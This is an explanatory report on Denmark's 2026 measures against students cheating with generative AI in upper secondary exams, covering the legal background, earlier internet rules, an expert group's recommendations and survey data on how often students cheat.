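# Denmark's 2026 rules on generative AI in schools

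## What are the new rules, and which students do they cover?

On 6 August 2026, Denmark's education minister, Magnus Heunicke, announced three measures against cheating with generative AI in upper secondary schools. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that produces text, images or sound in response to a user's instructions. Upper secondary school (*gymnasiet*) takes students aged about 16 to 19 and prepares them for higher education. Students who write a major exam paper at home must afterwards defend it orally by answering examiners' questions. Schools are to monitor students' screens during exams and filter traffic on the school network. The ministry also wants students to do more of their written work at school, under supervision.

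The Ministry of Education presented the measures together as a *strakspakke*, an emergency package. Heunicke, a Social Democrat, had promised one on 30 June in an interview with the newspaper Berlingske. He said students were obviously using AI in very inappropriate ways in some types of exam, according to B.T.'s *Regeringen vil bremse AI-brug i gymnasiet med strakspakke* (2026). The package came out a week before schools reopened. All three measures would start at once, according to *Gymnasieelevers skærme skal overvåges i kamp mod AI-snyd* (2026), a report in B.T. by the news agency Ritzau, based on the ministry's press release.

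"Starting at once" meant setting the work in motion, which is the sense of Ritzau's Danish verb, *igangsætte*. On the day of the announcement, the ministry still had to work out with schools how an oral defence should run. Much of the confusion in the foreign coverage comes from treating the package as a finished set of regulations, when it was a press release about three things of quite different legal weight. Telling them apart requires a little knowledge of Danish schools.

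### Programmes, papers and grades

Denmark has four upper secondary programmes. Stx, hhx and htx take three years, and hf (the Higher Preparatory Examination) takes two. Stx, the largest, is general and academic, while hhx leans towards business and htx towards technology. Section 6 of the Act on upper secondary education requires hf teachers to give weight to both theory and the use of their subjects in further study and jobs (*Bekendtgørelse af lov om de gymnasiale uddannelser*, Retsinformation, 2022). The hf exam alone qualifies students for professional degrees such as nursing and teaching, and those who take extra subjects can also qualify for university. Adults can also take the exam one subject at a time, which is called single-subject hf.

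Every hf student writes a *større skriftlige opgave*, or SSO, the programme's major written paper. According to nghf.dk's *Information om SSO* (2026), one school's guide for its own students, the student works alone in one or two subjects, at least one of them at B level or above (levels run from C up to A). The student must plan and investigate a problem with the methods of the subject, select and organise material, answer the question set, and handle summary, quotation, notes and references correctly. Apart from the planning and investigating, these are qualities of a finished text, which a chatbot can produce. Until August 2026, hf students had to deliver only the text.

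Stx students write a comparable paper, the *studieretningsprojekt* or SRP, as the final major project of their three years, and hhx and htx have their own version. These students then sit an oral exam on what they have written, a requirement older than the August package. In the summer of 2026, hf was the only one of the four programmes without such an exam. Five parties in parliament had agreed in November 2025 to add one to the SSO in a reformed version of single-subject hf. They described it as familiar from the three-year programmes in *Udmøntning af epx-aftalen* (2025), published by Børne- og Undervisningsministeriet (the Ministry of Children and Education, as it was then called).

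Danish schools use a seven-step scale (12, 10, 7, 4, 02, 00 and -3, with 02 as the lowest pass) for both year marks and exam grades. A year mark is the teacher's own judgement of a student's work over the year, including essays written at home. An exam grade is based on a single performance, and an external examiner, the *censor*, usually helps to set it. External examiners normally come from other schools, and they must know the subject and be qualified to teach it. They make exam grades comparable between schools, while year marks have no similar outside check.

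Final year marks and exam grades can differ. In December 2024 the National Agency for Education and Quality (Styrelsen for Undervisning og Kvalitet), the ministry's body for guidance and exams, opened an inquiry into grade discrepancies in the upper secondary programmes. According to its *Resultatnotat vedrørende tilsynet med karakterdiskrepans* (2026), it examined the issue again using grades from summer 2025. The balance between the two kinds of grade depends on the programme. An stx certificate includes both, while students who take hf subject by subject receive no final year marks and are graded only on exams.

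### Who decides

The exam rules that matter most here are in an executive order, which the agency issued on 5 January 2026 under powers that the Act gives the ministry. Unlike a minister's press release, the order binds schools. It is listed in Retsinformation, the state's legal database, as *Bekendtgørelse om gymnasiale prøver, prøver i de almene voksenuddannelser m.v.* ("the exam order"), and it combines rules from three older orders. The agency planned for it to apply from the summer exams of 2026, so schools had been through one exam season with it when Heunicke made his announcement.

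The order divides the work between the agency and the school. The agency fixes exam dates, sets practical requirements and publishes a list of the aids students may use in each exam. The school writes local exam rules and must make them available in good time before each exam period. The head answers to the agency for how the school runs its exams. If a teacher or invigilator suspects cheating, the head investigates and decides the case. The penalty for obtaining improper help or using a forbidden aid is expulsion from the exam or, in the upper secondary programmes, a grade of -3.

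Generative AI was already a forbidden aid in exams. Under § 30, students may not use it unless the rules for that exam or the agency's list allow it. When the agency sent the draft out for comment, in Styrelsen for Undervisning og Kvalitet's *Høring over udkast til bekendtgørelse om gymnasiale prøver* (2025), it told schools and organisations that it was writing down existing rules on AI without changing them. The August package adds no new prohibition, but it changes how schools enforce the existing one and where students do their writing.

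Under § 3, the agency may set rules for a particular exam that depart from the exam order and from the subject's curriculum (*læreplan*), in which the ministry normally lays down how students are examined. This is how a minister could promise a new exam requirement in August for students already enrolled. Older orders spread this power over many paragraphs. In its October 2025 letter, the agency explained that collecting it in one place would leave room to develop future exams. The agency can also revise the list of permitted aids without issuing a new order.

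### The oral defence

All the main accounts agree that the oral defence is mandatory for the students it covers, but they differ widely on which students those are.

Ritzau's Danish report describes the narrowest requirement, an oral defence of the SSO in hf. Orie's CNN report, *Danish high schoolers will have to verbally defend written assignments*, says the requirement covers "all exams written at home" and applies to upper secondary students, including those in hf. Two other articles describe it more broadly. The summary under the headline of The Guardian's *Students using AI to cheat will face stricter rules, says Danish government* (2026) says teenagers will have to defend their "essays". *На борба с AI преписването*, a Bulgarian article that cites CNN, says Danish students will have to defend all their written homework.

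The fuller text of the Guardian's report, which Antena 3's *Avem o problemă cu trişatul cu ajutorul AI în licee* relayed in Romanian, suggests how this happened. It first describes the measure generally, as an oral defence of exam papers written at home, then says that about 9,000 students a year write an SSO and will now have to defend it. The ministry most likely stated a principle and then named the case to which it applied. Forbes BiH's *Srednjoškolci u Danskoj će pismene radove morati i usmeno braniti* interprets the measure the same way, reporting that the defence covers exams written at home and primarily affects the SSO writers.

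The narrow version and CNN's are closer than they look, because students in stx, hhx and htx already faced an oral exam on their major paper. Once hf students do too, it becomes roughly true that upper secondary students defend the big exam papers they write at home, although only the SSO's rules have changed. This is somewhat uncertain because Finance.ua's *Данія посилює правила для учнів середніх шкіл, щоб запобігти шахрайству зі ШІ*, whose text follows a Euronews report, says the defence applies to all written tests taken at home and "also" to the SSO, which suggests there are others. But neither it nor the other reports name any.

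The oral defence in the August package applies to one exam paper in one programme, not to essays or homework. An essay that a 17-year-old writes at home for a Danish teacher is not an exam. The teacher grades it, and it counts towards the year mark. News coverage omitted the word "exam" and presented the measure as covering all written work in every programme.

Sources disagree about what the figure of 9,000 counts. Antena 3 and TechRepublic's *Denmark Adds Oral Defenses to Curb AI Cheating in High Schools* (2026) give it as the number of students who write an SSO each year, while Orie gives it as the number enrolled in hf. Both are unlikely to be right, because the programme lasts two years and a student writes the paper once, so enrolment should be well above the yearly number of papers. The figure is more likely the yearly number.

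The ministry could easily give the duty legal force by having the SSO's curriculum rewritten, or the agency could do so by using its power under § 3 to set a different rule for this exam alone. Neither Ritzau nor Orie mentions a legal act issued alongside the announcement, so the policy seems to have been settled on 6 August but not yet made legally binding. Students who began hf in 2025 might lose the old arrangement. If the curriculum changes, § 17 of the exam order means that examinees cannot expect to take an exam under the original curriculum, except at the August sitting.

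The agency will also have to decide whether the SSO paper itself counts toward the grade. Under the exam order, a written product in an oral exam can either be part of what the examiners grade or only a condition for being examined, in which case the grade comes from the conversation alone. The difference is large for students who let a chatbot do the writing, because a polished text can lift the grade of someone who struggles to explain it only if the text is graded. It is unclear from the reports of the announcement which role the SSO paper will have, but TechRepublic's description, in which students submit the paper and then also defend it, fits the first somewhat better.

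The idea was not new in August 2026, because the agreement of November 2025 already listed the SSO "with oral defence" in its table of contents for the new single-subject exam. The Social Democrats, Venstre and the Moderates, who then formed the government, signed it together with the Socialist People's Party and the Danish People's Party. The agreement rebuilds upper secondary education around a new vocationally oriented programme, epx, and never mentions AI. The parties made it a condition that the general two-year hf for young people would be abolished under the reform. Heunicke's measure therefore brings forward a change that five parties had already accepted, and applies it to a programme that is being phased out. That probably made it the easiest of the available reforms to announce at short notice.

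Neither report makes clear whether the defence also applied from August 2026 to adults who take the hf exam subject by subject, who write an SSO as well. Orie ties the defence to the two-year programme, while Ritzau writes only "hf", which could include these adults. The 2025 agreement would eventually extend the defence to them.

### Screen monitoring and network filters

Screen monitoring is software that records or shows what is on a student's computer during an exam. A network filter is a firewall that blocks chosen websites and services on the school's network, and the ministry wants it to run during lessons as well as exams.

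News reports disagree on whether schools must use monitoring tools and install firewalls or have only been asked to. Antena 3, following the Guardian, says schools are "obliged" to do both, and Finance.ua, following Euronews, reports the same. Orie wrote that the ministry "is also calling on" schools to do it, and TechRepublic likewise describes the government as "calling for" the tools. The difference matters because a school has to answer to the agency for ignoring a duty, but not for ignoring a request.

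The headline of Ritzau's report says that screens *skal overvåges* ("must be monitored" or "are to be monitored"), and the text presents both monitoring and the oral defence as things the minister is launching. Ritzau uses *opfordre* ("urge") only for writing at school. If the ministry had merely been urging schools to monitor screens, Ritzau would probably have used the same verb for both. Together with the two accounts that speak of an obligation, this makes it more likely than not that the ministry meant monitoring as a requirement.

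Although monitoring software was meant to be a requirement, nothing in the exam order's chapters on planning, organising and holding exams compels a school to run it. The order is a better guide on this point than the newspapers. Under § 23, a school must supervise its exams and hold them in conditions that keep students from communicating improperly or using forbidden aids. That duty was already binding before August. Under § 7, the school's local exam rules must cover, among many other things, the logging of network activity and the monitoring of students' computers, so a school has to tell students its rules on monitoring. Based on the text as it stood on 6 August, a head could argue that having invigilators walk between the desks was enough supervision.

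CNN's wording is closer to the law as it stood, and the Guardian's is probably closer to what the ministry intended. The agency can easily bring the rules into line with that intention, because § 6 lets it set detailed requirements for the practical running of exams and publish them on the ministry's website, without a new order or a vote in parliament. A school without monitoring in August 2026 would therefore have been unwise to assume that it could continue that way.

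Whether the ministry has ordered monitoring or only recommended it matters less to the individual student than to the school's head. Once a school has written monitoring into its local exam rules, those rules apply to everyone who sits an exam there, and under § 37 the school may expel a student from the exam for breaking them, for example by switching off the monitoring software.

Filtering during ordinary lessons has a weaker legal basis, because the exam order covers only exams. For everyday teaching, the agency has issued advice. Børne- og Undervisningsministeriet's *Generativ kunstig intelligens på gymnasiale uddannelser* first recommends that each school's management set a common direction for the use of generative AI. A school could decide to block ChatGPT in every lesson, but one where teachers use a chatbot in class might choose differently. If the ministry wants to make the filter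 compulsory in lessons too, it will need a legal basis other than the exam order.

### More writing at school

The reports all say that the ministry "urges" schools to let students do more of their written assignments on the premises, under controlled conditions. No legal instrument backs this appeal, and none is needed because schools were always free to do it. None of the reports specifies a number of hours, a share of assignments or a list of subjects. The head and teachers at each school decide, and a school that changes nothing breaks no rule.

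According to Antena 3, the ministry's reasons are that teachers can then follow how students work, give them relevant feedback and assess them more accurately. The last reason points to the year mark. Written exams are already supervised, and the SSO now has an oral defence, but the weekly and monthly assignments that feed into year marks have neither. The package offers only the appeal for these assignments, although they make up most of what a student writes in three years of stx. The appeal has the widest reach of all the measures, so it is somewhat odd that it is the only one the ministry plainly left optional.

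The organisations representing schools and their heads (Danske Gymnasier), teachers (GL) and students (DGS) all welcomed the package and asked for more. Orie reported that GL's chair, Anders Frikke, proposed that students should have to declare where they have used AI in major papers and should prepare for oral exams without access to it. Neither proposal was among the three measures. DGS's chair, Oscar Tønsberg Hoffmann, wanted the extra writing at school organised so that students learn more from it, "rather than simply moving the work from home to school".

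A week later DGS was less satisfied. In B.T.'s *Gymnasieelever ser gråzoner ved AI og inviterer minister til møde* (2026), it complained that upper secondary schools still lacked clear guidelines on using AI and that students lacked good teaching about AI, both as a tool and as a subject. The association invited the minister to a meeting open to everyone with a stake in the sector. The complaint is reasonable, because although the ministry hoped its measures would help clarify when students may not use AI, according to Antena 3, the package is about catching misuse in exams and moving work to places where misuse is harder. A student who wonders in August 2026 whether a chatbot may suggest an outline for a history essay will find no answer in the package and has to ask the teacher.

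### Three students in August 2026

Under the new package, an hf student who is about to start the second year and still has to write the SSO will also have to discuss the paper with examiners. A year earlier, the student would only have had to hand in the paper with a signed confirmation that it contained no improper help and no one else's work. That confirmation is still required. In August it was not known how long the discussion would last or how much it would count. In written exams at school, the student should expect some form of screen monitoring, on terms set out in the school's local rules. The head may also move more of the ordinary written work into school hours.

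A student's age doesn't affect whether the rules apply. The 16-to-19 age range given in some reports describes the typical student. A 35-year-old who enrols in the two-year hf programme writes the same SSO as younger students and has to defend it.

The rules change less for a 17-year-old stx student. The SRP already ended in an oral exam, so the best-known part of the package is not new for this student. The list of things forbidden in written exams does not get longer either. The rules that nghf.dk issued for written exams in the 2025-26 school year already prohibited all forms of AI, including ChatGPT and Copilot, along with web searches, Google Translate, Grammarly and messages to the outside world. The student may be more likely to get caught if the school had no monitoring or filtering before and now introduces it. Homework essays need no oral defence, although foreign headlines suggested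 they do, but the teacher may ask for more of them to be written in class. The same applies to hhx and htx students.

The package does not apply to a 14-year-old, who is in the seventh or eighth grade of the *grundskole*, the Danish primary and lower secondary school. The rules on AI there were the same when school resumed in August 2026 as before the summer holiday. The exams at the end of the *grundskole* come under a separate executive order, Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse om folkeskolens prøver*, which is based on different legislation. Ritzau described all three measures as applying to the upper secondary programmes, and none of the other accounts mentions a new rule for younger pupils that month. Antena 3 reported that a national strategy on AI for all schools was still in preparation at the time.

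## What rules applied before, and why did the government act in 2026?

Danish students could once use the open internet in some written exams. Schools began trying this in 2008, and the ministry decided to end it in 2017 because of cheating, five years before ChatGPT existed. The ban on generative AI grew out of the rules that followed. By the time Heunicke announced his package of three measures, the agency or the ministry's advisers had already proposed something similar to each one.

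### The internet years

Between 2008 and 2010, about 15 schools let students go online during written exams in six subjects, including Danish, mathematics and business economics. *Prüfungen mit Computern und Internet im dänischen Schulsystem* (Stade, 2017) reprints an email in which Frederik Kolind, a ministry official, explained why. He wrote that students already used the internet in class every day and that many curricula required them to find and assess information online, so exams should test those skills. After a positive evaluation, the ministry made internet access compulsory in four exams (Danish and English in hhx and htx) and let schools choose whether to allow it in a range of others. In the summer of 2017, 33,947 students at 176 schools were due to sit at least one exam with internet access.

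In *Danish pupils use web in exams*, Hobson (2009) reported for the BBC from a pilot school south of Copenhagen that students could use the whole web during exams but were not allowed to email each other or anyone else. Nobody could stop a student from emailing a question to a friend. Officials relied on students' integrity, according to eSchool News' summary of the BBC report, also titled *Danish pupils use web in exams* (2009).

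By 2016 that trust was weakening. Annette Nordstrøm Hansen, then head of the teachers' union GL, said that internet access made cheating easier and that she thought the problem had grown, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Danish secondary school teachers say cheating is becoming a serious problem* (2016). The newspaper Berlingske ran a series on exam cheating the following spring. Undervisningsministeriet's *Adgang til internettet som fagligt hjælpemiddel ved prøverne i de gymnasiale uddannelser* (2017), a note on the ministry's planned rules, drew on that series. Firms were selling finished exam answers, and students were contacting helpers outside the room through Facebook, email and text messages. Of the 67 written exam papers then in use, 21 allowed the internet, and 17 of those were trial versions that schools could choose instead of the traditional paper. The ministry had also asked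 Norway, Sweden, Finland, the Netherlands and the three Baltic countries about their rules. None of them allowed the internet as an aid in national exams at the time, although Norway planned to allow it in some subjects from 2018.

The education minister, Merete Riisager, decided to abolish free internet access in exams. Three members of parliament called her before the education committee to respond to teachers and researchers who thought the decision clashed with a recent reform's emphasis on digital skills. In her speaking notes, Undervisningsministeriet's *Svar på spørgsmål AK og AL* (2017), Riisager argued that exams should show what students know, not how quickly they can search. She added that the internet had mostly worked as a reference book when Denmark first allowed it in exams, but that social networks had since become a much larger part of it. Students could now also use it to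 get answers from other people. Much the same objection would later apply to chatbots, which can answer for students without another person's help.

Riisager gave teachers and students time to prepare for the change. The new rules covered students who started after 1 August 2017, and the 17 trial exams kept their internet access until the summer of 2019. The same round of reforms banned mobile phones in exams and introduced the grade of -3 as a penalty for cheating, and both rules still apply. A national program for monitoring students' computers followed in 2019.

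### How ChatGPT came under the ban

Existing rules already kept ChatGPT out of upper secondary exams when it appeared in November 2022. In April 2023 the ministry's adviser on IT subjects told teachers that the rules on aids barred students from using ChatGPT or similar tools in these exams (Børne- og Undervisningsministeriet, *Nyhedsbrev fra fagkonsulenten i it-fagene*, 2023). On 1 May the agency gave fuller reasons in a letter to all upper secondary teachers (Styrelsen for Undervisning og Kvalitet, *Vedr. snyd med digitale hjælpemidler ved sommerens skriftlige prøver*, 2023). An exam answer had to be the student's own independent work, so students could not use AI for any part of the process, including research, writing, proofreading and editing. They could also go online only to reach course material that they could not store on their computers, which ruled out web-based chatbots.

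The agency, Styrelsen for Undervisning og Kvalitet, also wrote to students that day, under the clickbait-style heading *Han brugte ChatGPT ved prøven. Du gætter aldrig hvad der så skete* ("He used ChatGPT in the exam. You'll never guess what happened next").

Its letter to teachers advised against using software that claims to detect AI text, because the known tools produced too many false accusations. The letter also advised that a school worried about AI in everyday written work could require students to be present for some of their *fordybelsestid*, the hours set aside for written assignments, so that the teacher could follow the work as it happened. The third measure of the August package, introduced three years later, is essentially the same and has about the same legal force.

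### The expert group of 2023–24

A week after the letter, Styrelsen for Undervisning og Kvalitet's *Kommissorium for ekspertgruppe om ChatGPT og andre digitale hjælpemidler* (2023) set out the task of a nine-member expert group. The group was to recommend how schools could hold exams so that students could not cheat with ChatGPT or other digital aids. It could consider both excluding and allowing such tools, but its proposals could not cost extra money. Its work covered the *grundskole*, youth education and adult education. The chair was Birgitte Vedersø, who had led upper secondary schools for 23 years and had once chaired Danske Gymnasier. The other members were teachers, a university rector, professors and a researcher on plagiarism.

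In *Anbefalinger* (April 2024), the Ekspertgruppen om ChatGPT og andre digitale hjælpemidler found the ban on AI in exams hard to supervise and held that nobody could prove a student had cheated with AI, since no tool could settle the question. Vedersø was blunter when she presented the work to a professional audience that May. In her slides, *Generativ kunstig intelligens i skolen* (2024), she wrote that students were trying to get round the total ban, effective supervision was impossible, and the rules were unclear to teachers and students.

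"Impossible" is probably too strong for exams held at school, and it is her word, not the group's. In its preliminary advice of December 2023, the group had asked schools to tighten supervision, for example with monitoring software. It had also asked the ministry to look into guideline requirements for such software and into closed digital environments where AI would not run. Those proposals make sense only if supervision can achieve something. Her verdict is much harder to dispute for papers that students write at home over days or weeks. The group did not estimate how many students were evading the ban in either case.

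Its main recommendation was that exams should "stand on two legs", with some testing students without digital aids and others testing them with such aids, including AI. It described seven types of exam:

- a short written exam at school without digital aids
- an oral exam after brief preparation at school, with or without digital aids
- a longer written exam at school with digital aids
- a case exam, in which students work on a realistic problem, often in groups
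- a portfolio exam, based on work from the course
- a product exam, in which the student makes something, such as a report or a film, and presents it orally
- an oral exam after long preparation at home, for example 24 hours

Students could use AI in the last five. In the case, portfolio and product exams, they would have to explain how they had used it and why it improved the result, and the examiners would take this into account. The group thought this would largely remove the question of cheating with digital aids. This slightly evades the mandate, which asked how to prevent cheating, because it makes what was cheating under the old rules part of the exam. But the group also held that basic skills had become more important with AI, and that exams without aids could still make up a large share of the total.

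The other three recommendations concerned the pace of exam changes and teaching. Upper secondary students normally had to know the form of an exam when they began the subject, so a change could take three years to take full effect. The group wanted to cut the notice to one school year and to trial new types of exam. It also asked school leaders to make AI a strategic priority, and teachers to bring it into lessons where it helped students learn.

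### What the ministry adopted

The education minister at the time, Mattias Tesfaye, made few promises. He wrote to parliament's education committee that the recommendations expressed only the views of the nine members (Børne- og Undervisningsministeriet, 2024). He said the agency would bear the recommendations in mind in the coming years and start several trials of new exams, first in youth and adult education.

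Trials followed. Arbiterz's *Danish High School Students to Use AI in English Oral Exams* reported one from 2026 that lets students use generative AI while preparing for an oral exam in English. The exam order of January 2026 also made it easier for the agency to alter exams, a step towards the faster pace that the group wanted. The central idea, a regular place for AI in ordinary exams, went no further than the trials. Børne- og Undervisningsministeriet's *Kortlægning af bedømmelsespraksis i gymnasiet i lyset af generativ AI* (2025) notes that, because of the general ban, there was little experience of handling AI in exams.

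The agency issued ten recommendations for teaching in November 2024 and a corrected edition in January 2025. They encourage schools to teach about generative AI, with it and without it. Leaders and teachers should have clear expectations of their students and take responsibility for improving how they use the technology, according to emu.dk (2024), the ministry's teaching portal. Each school decides what those expectations are. This fits the Danish tradition of giving schools considerable freedom, but students at neighbouring schools can face different rules for the same kind of essay. The students who complained about grey areas in August 2026 were partly objecting to this arrangement.

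Schools have much less discretion over AI in exams. A legal guide appeared in January 2026, but guidance cannot make AI lawful in an exam. According to the 23 February edition of the list of aids, Børne- og Undervisningsministeriet's *Hjælpemiddeloversigt til de gymnasiale prøver* (2026), the complete rules consist of the exam order, the curricula and the list itself, which overrides outdated guidance. Under the list, students may use the ordinary spelling checker in their word processor, but not a function that rewrites sentences. They may use the mathematics program Maple, but not its AI package, which connects to ChatGPT. When preparing an exam project at home, they may use the internet and all other digital aids except generative AI, unless that exam has its own rule.

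The order also reversed the default for digital tools. Under Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse om adgangen til at medbringe og anvende udstyr*, an order from March 2018, students could use aids, including digital ones, unless the rules for an exam restricted them. Under the 2026 order, they may not use digital tools unless the rules allow them. The agency maintained that this changed nothing in practice, which is plausible because it already listed permitted and forbidden tools for each subject. But anyone who wants a new tool admitted now has to make the case for it. School heads cannot make an exception even for students with disabilities, because § 24 allows them special aids but excludes generative AI. Vedersø had named these students among those who lost out under the ban.

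### The summer of 2026

Schools pressed for stronger measures. Danske Gymnasier, the association of schools and their heads, set out five proposals in *5 forslag til, hvordan AI imødegås i gymnasiet* (2025), and school heads made new demands in May 2026. A new government, known as the *firkløverregering* ("four-leaf clover government"), then took office and published its political platform in June (Regeringen, 2026). Heunicke became the minister responsible for responding to the schools.

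When he promised an emergency package on 30 June, his case was stronger because that summer's graduates were the first to have had access to generative AI throughout upper secondary school. B.T. linked the announcement to press reports of weaker skills, including interviews with 25 teachers and spot checks that found falling grades in written exams. In 2023 the ministry had mainly worried that grades would stop measuring what students could do, but by 2026 there was also concern that students' skills were declining.

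The June announcement was broader than the three measures of 6 August. According to B.T., the government would rethink both homework and final exams, and group exams, held at school without access to AI, were set to return. The August measures did not include group exams, but B.T. reported that Heunicke said the government was beginning with these three, so he may return to the idea. Știrile ProTV's *Țara în care elevii vor trebui să își susțină oral eseurile* reported that he also planned to talk to schools, teachers and students about protecting students' ability to think independently.

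No source fully explains why the government acted in 2026 rather than in 2024, when the expert group had already described the problem. The most likely explanation is that the first full AI cohort coincided with a new minister and a set of measures that needed little preparation. The oral defence was already in the reform agreement of November 2025. Many schools had monitoring software before the expert group finished its work, and the agency had suggested supervised writing in 2023. Designing new exams in which students may use AI would have taken years of trials, too long for an emergency package.

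The government moved faster than it had before. Riisager had allowed almost two years before the trial exams lost internet access, and the expert group had wanted students to know the form of an exam at least one school year ahead. Heunicke announced the oral defence a week before term, so hf students entering their second year got at most a school year's notice.

### Did Denmark reverse course?

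Denmark's exam rules changed less in August 2026 than the government's apparent turn against technology suggests. Denmark had let students use the internet in exams when its neighbours did not, and its expert group wanted AI in exams too. But a few months after a trial with AI began, the government was promising to monitor screens.

| | Before the August package | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Major paper in hf (SSO) | Student hands in a text | Student must also defend it orally |
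| Written exams at school | School must supervise but chooses how | Ministry wants screen monitoring and network filters |
| School network during lessons | School decides what to block | Ministry wants filters here too |
| Ordinary written work | School decides where students write | Same, but the ministry urges more writing at school |
| Generative AI in exams | Forbidden unless the rules allow it | No change |
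| Trial with AI in English oral exams | AI allowed during preparation | No change announced |
| AI in teaching | School decides | No change, though filters could limit access |
| Spelling checkers, approved dictionaries and mathematics programs in exams | Allowed within limits | No change |
| Internet for exam projects prepared at home | Allowed | No change |

The actual reversal came in 2017 and concerned the internet. Generative AI had never been allowed in ordinary exams, and the ban Heunicke wanted schools to enforce was already more than three years old.

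There is a better case that policy reversed direction. The expert group wanted schools to shift their attention from cheating to learning, and warned that a focus on control could damage trust between teachers and students. The August package is mostly about control. The contrast is clearest in the oral defence, which closely resembles the group's product exam, where the product can be a major written paper. In the group's version, the student may use AI and has to explain how. Heunicke adopted the conversation with the examiners, but nothing in the reports of his announcement suggests that he lifted the ban on AI for the paper. An hf student who has used a chatbot therefore has a reason to hide it from the examiners, although the group wanted students to discuss their use of AI.

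## What counts as cheating with AI, and how common is it?

A student who uses generative AI in a Danish exam is cheating unless the rules for that exam allow it. No national rule defines cheating with AI in homework, which is where most of the evidence on AI cheating in Denmark comes from. Roughly half to two thirds of final-year students have probably cheated with AI at least once by their own standards, though far fewer do it regularly. The main survey did not ask about supervised exams, where the August package is strictest.

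### What the rules forbid

The exam order penalises students for getting improper help, for example from a classmate, or using forbidden aids such as generative AI. It makes no difference whether a chatbot wrote the whole answer or one sentence of it.

The school or the teacher sets the rules for ordinary essays, so a school may have to expel a student from an exam for something a teacher recommended the week before.

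| Request to a chatbot | In an exam, or in an exam paper written at home | In ordinary homework |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a concept | Forbidden | Allowed unless the school or teacher has ruled it out |
| Suggest an outline | Forbidden | Unclear: depends on the school, and often on the teacher |
| Correct a draft | Forbidden, though an ordinary spelling checker is allowed | Unclear, especially if the chatbot rewrites sentences |
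| Write the essay | Forbidden | Cheating by any normal standard if the student hands it in as their own |

The exceptions are exams with their own rules on AI, such as the trial in English oral exams.

The exam rules are clearly written but can have odd results. A student writing an SSO may look up a theory on Wikipedia but may not ask ChatGPT to explain it. If the student had asked ChatGPT about the theory in an ordinary lesson a month earlier and then used what they learned in the SSO, it would be hard to call that cheating. Nobody could tell from the finished paper when the student had asked.

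### The grey areas

Many schools have no written rules on which uses of AI are allowed in homework. In a November 2025 survey of its member schools, Danske Gymnasier (2025) found that 57% had written guidelines on AI for students and 48% had them for teachers. Among the schools that had either, 93% thought their teachers knew the guidelines at least to some extent. Where there are no written guidelines for students, individual teachers may still give clear instructions, but the rules may then differ from one teacher to another.

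This is the background to DGS's complaint in August 2026. Its chair, Oscar Tønsberg Hoffmann, said it was "no wonder" that students were unsure what counted as cheating when the grey areas were so large, B.T. reported. DGS called an "AI summit" for 14 September to bring together students, teachers, school heads, researchers and politicians. The minister named among the participants was Christina Egelund, who is responsible for research, higher education and digitalisation, but Heunicke's ministry sets the exam rules.

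The summit had no visible effect on those rules in the following weeks. When Heunicke commented on new exam results at the end of October, he promised further initiatives but did not mention clearer guidelines for students.

Hoffmann, who had only just finished upper secondary school when he took over as chair, also had a personal reason to care about the issue. His favourite teacher had accused him of using AI to cheat in an assignment, according to Politiken's *Hans yndlingslærer anklagede ham for ai-snyd* (2026). Such accusations are difficult to settle because software cannot reliably identify AI text and a student has little evidence to offer in defence except notes and drafts. Vague guidelines make this harder, since the teacher and the student may agree on what the student did but disagree on whether it was cheating.

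### The survey of 1,411 students

The best evidence on how students use AI is *Elevers brug af AI i gymnasiet*, a report from the Danish Evaluation Institute (EVA), a public body that studies education. Between January and May 2025, EVA surveyed 1,411 students in their final year of stx and hhx and linked their answers to official records of their grades and family background. These students had started upper secondary school in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out.

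EVA first planned a stratified sample of schools, but too few responded, so it invited every institution with stx or hhx. Of 151 institutions, 57 signed up and 38 ended up in the data. EVA asked each school to choose three classes, and teachers ran the survey during lessons. Schools put forward 178 classes, of which 71 took part. This 40% response rate leaves out the schools that put forward no classes.

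The capital region has 34% of all students in these programmes but only 8% of those in the survey. Stx students, students from high-income homes and students who had top grades in 9th grade are also underrepresented. EVA weighted the answers to correct for this, but the results barely changed. The share using AI daily, for example, fell from 34% to 32%. This is somewhat reassuring, but weighting cannot correct for differences between the classes that schools chose for the survey and those they did not.

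The survey also left out htx and hf. It therefore contains no direct evidence on the students who must now defend an SSO.

Only 7% of the students never used AI for schoolwork, while 34% used it every day and another 35% at least once a week. They most often used it to have concepts and subject matter explained. In *AI i matematikundervisningen på gymnasiet*, Larsen, Svendsen and colleagues (2025) found something similar in a smaller survey about mathematics, in which 153 students mainly described AI as a support.

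EVA asked students who used AI how often they used it for various purposes in assignments they handed in, on a scale from 0 (never) to 10 (always).

| Use of AI in assignments | Share answering above 5 |
|---|---|
| Getting ideas for content and structure | 55% |
| Brainstorming themes or research questions | 48% |
| Getting feedback on their own sentences or paragraphs | 47% |
| Having it explain how to solve a specific task | 37% |
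| Writing whole sections that the student then edits | 23% |
| Writing whole sections that the student leaves unchanged | 5% |

Few students regularly hand in unedited chatbot text, but nearly a quarter often start from it. EVA also asked students to imagine that ChatGPT had drafted a Danish assignment for them. On average, they said they would change 86% of the draft before handing it in, and 38% said they would change all of it. Only 5% would hand in an assignment that was mostly AI text. Students probably overestimate how much they would rewrite for a real assignment.

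### How many students cheat?

EVA asked the students to write down when they thought using AI for schoolwork was cheating, and to keep that definition in mind for the questions that followed. Most described some form of copying text directly from AI. When EVA asked how much of an assignment a student could copy unchanged before it became cheating, the average answer was 23%. About a tenth would accept more than half, and 2% would accept all of it.

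By these standards, two thirds of the students had used AI to cheat on their own assignments at least once during upper secondary school. Of the students, 35% had done so one to three times, 16% four to nine times and 16% ten times or more.

The figure for group work was even higher, at 87%, but students were asked whether their *group* had used AI to cheat. If one member of a group of four pastes in an answer from ChatGPT, all four can truthfully answer yes, so the figure probably overstates how many students have used AI to cheat themselves.

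The two-thirds figure may also be slightly too high. It covers only 1,304 students. EVA explains that students could skip the questions on cheating, but only five skipped the one on group work. The number is also very close to the 1,311 students who used AI at all, which suggests that EVA asked only them this question. If so, and if students who never use AI have not cheated with it, the share among all students is about 61%.

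Students may not answer honestly, particularly in a classroom with their teacher nearby. To check this, EVA included a list experiment, a method for asking about sensitive behaviour without making anyone confess. Half the students saw three harmless statements and said how many applied to them, but not which ones. The other half saw the same three plus a fourth: "I have used AI tools to cheat in an assignment". The difference between the two halves' average counts is the estimated share of students who have used AI to cheat in an assignment.

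The result was 47%, well below the two thirds who admitted cheating when asked directly. EVA had expected a higher result, because students should be more honest when nobody can identify their answer. It concluded that the direct figure was fairly accurate and, if anything, too low.

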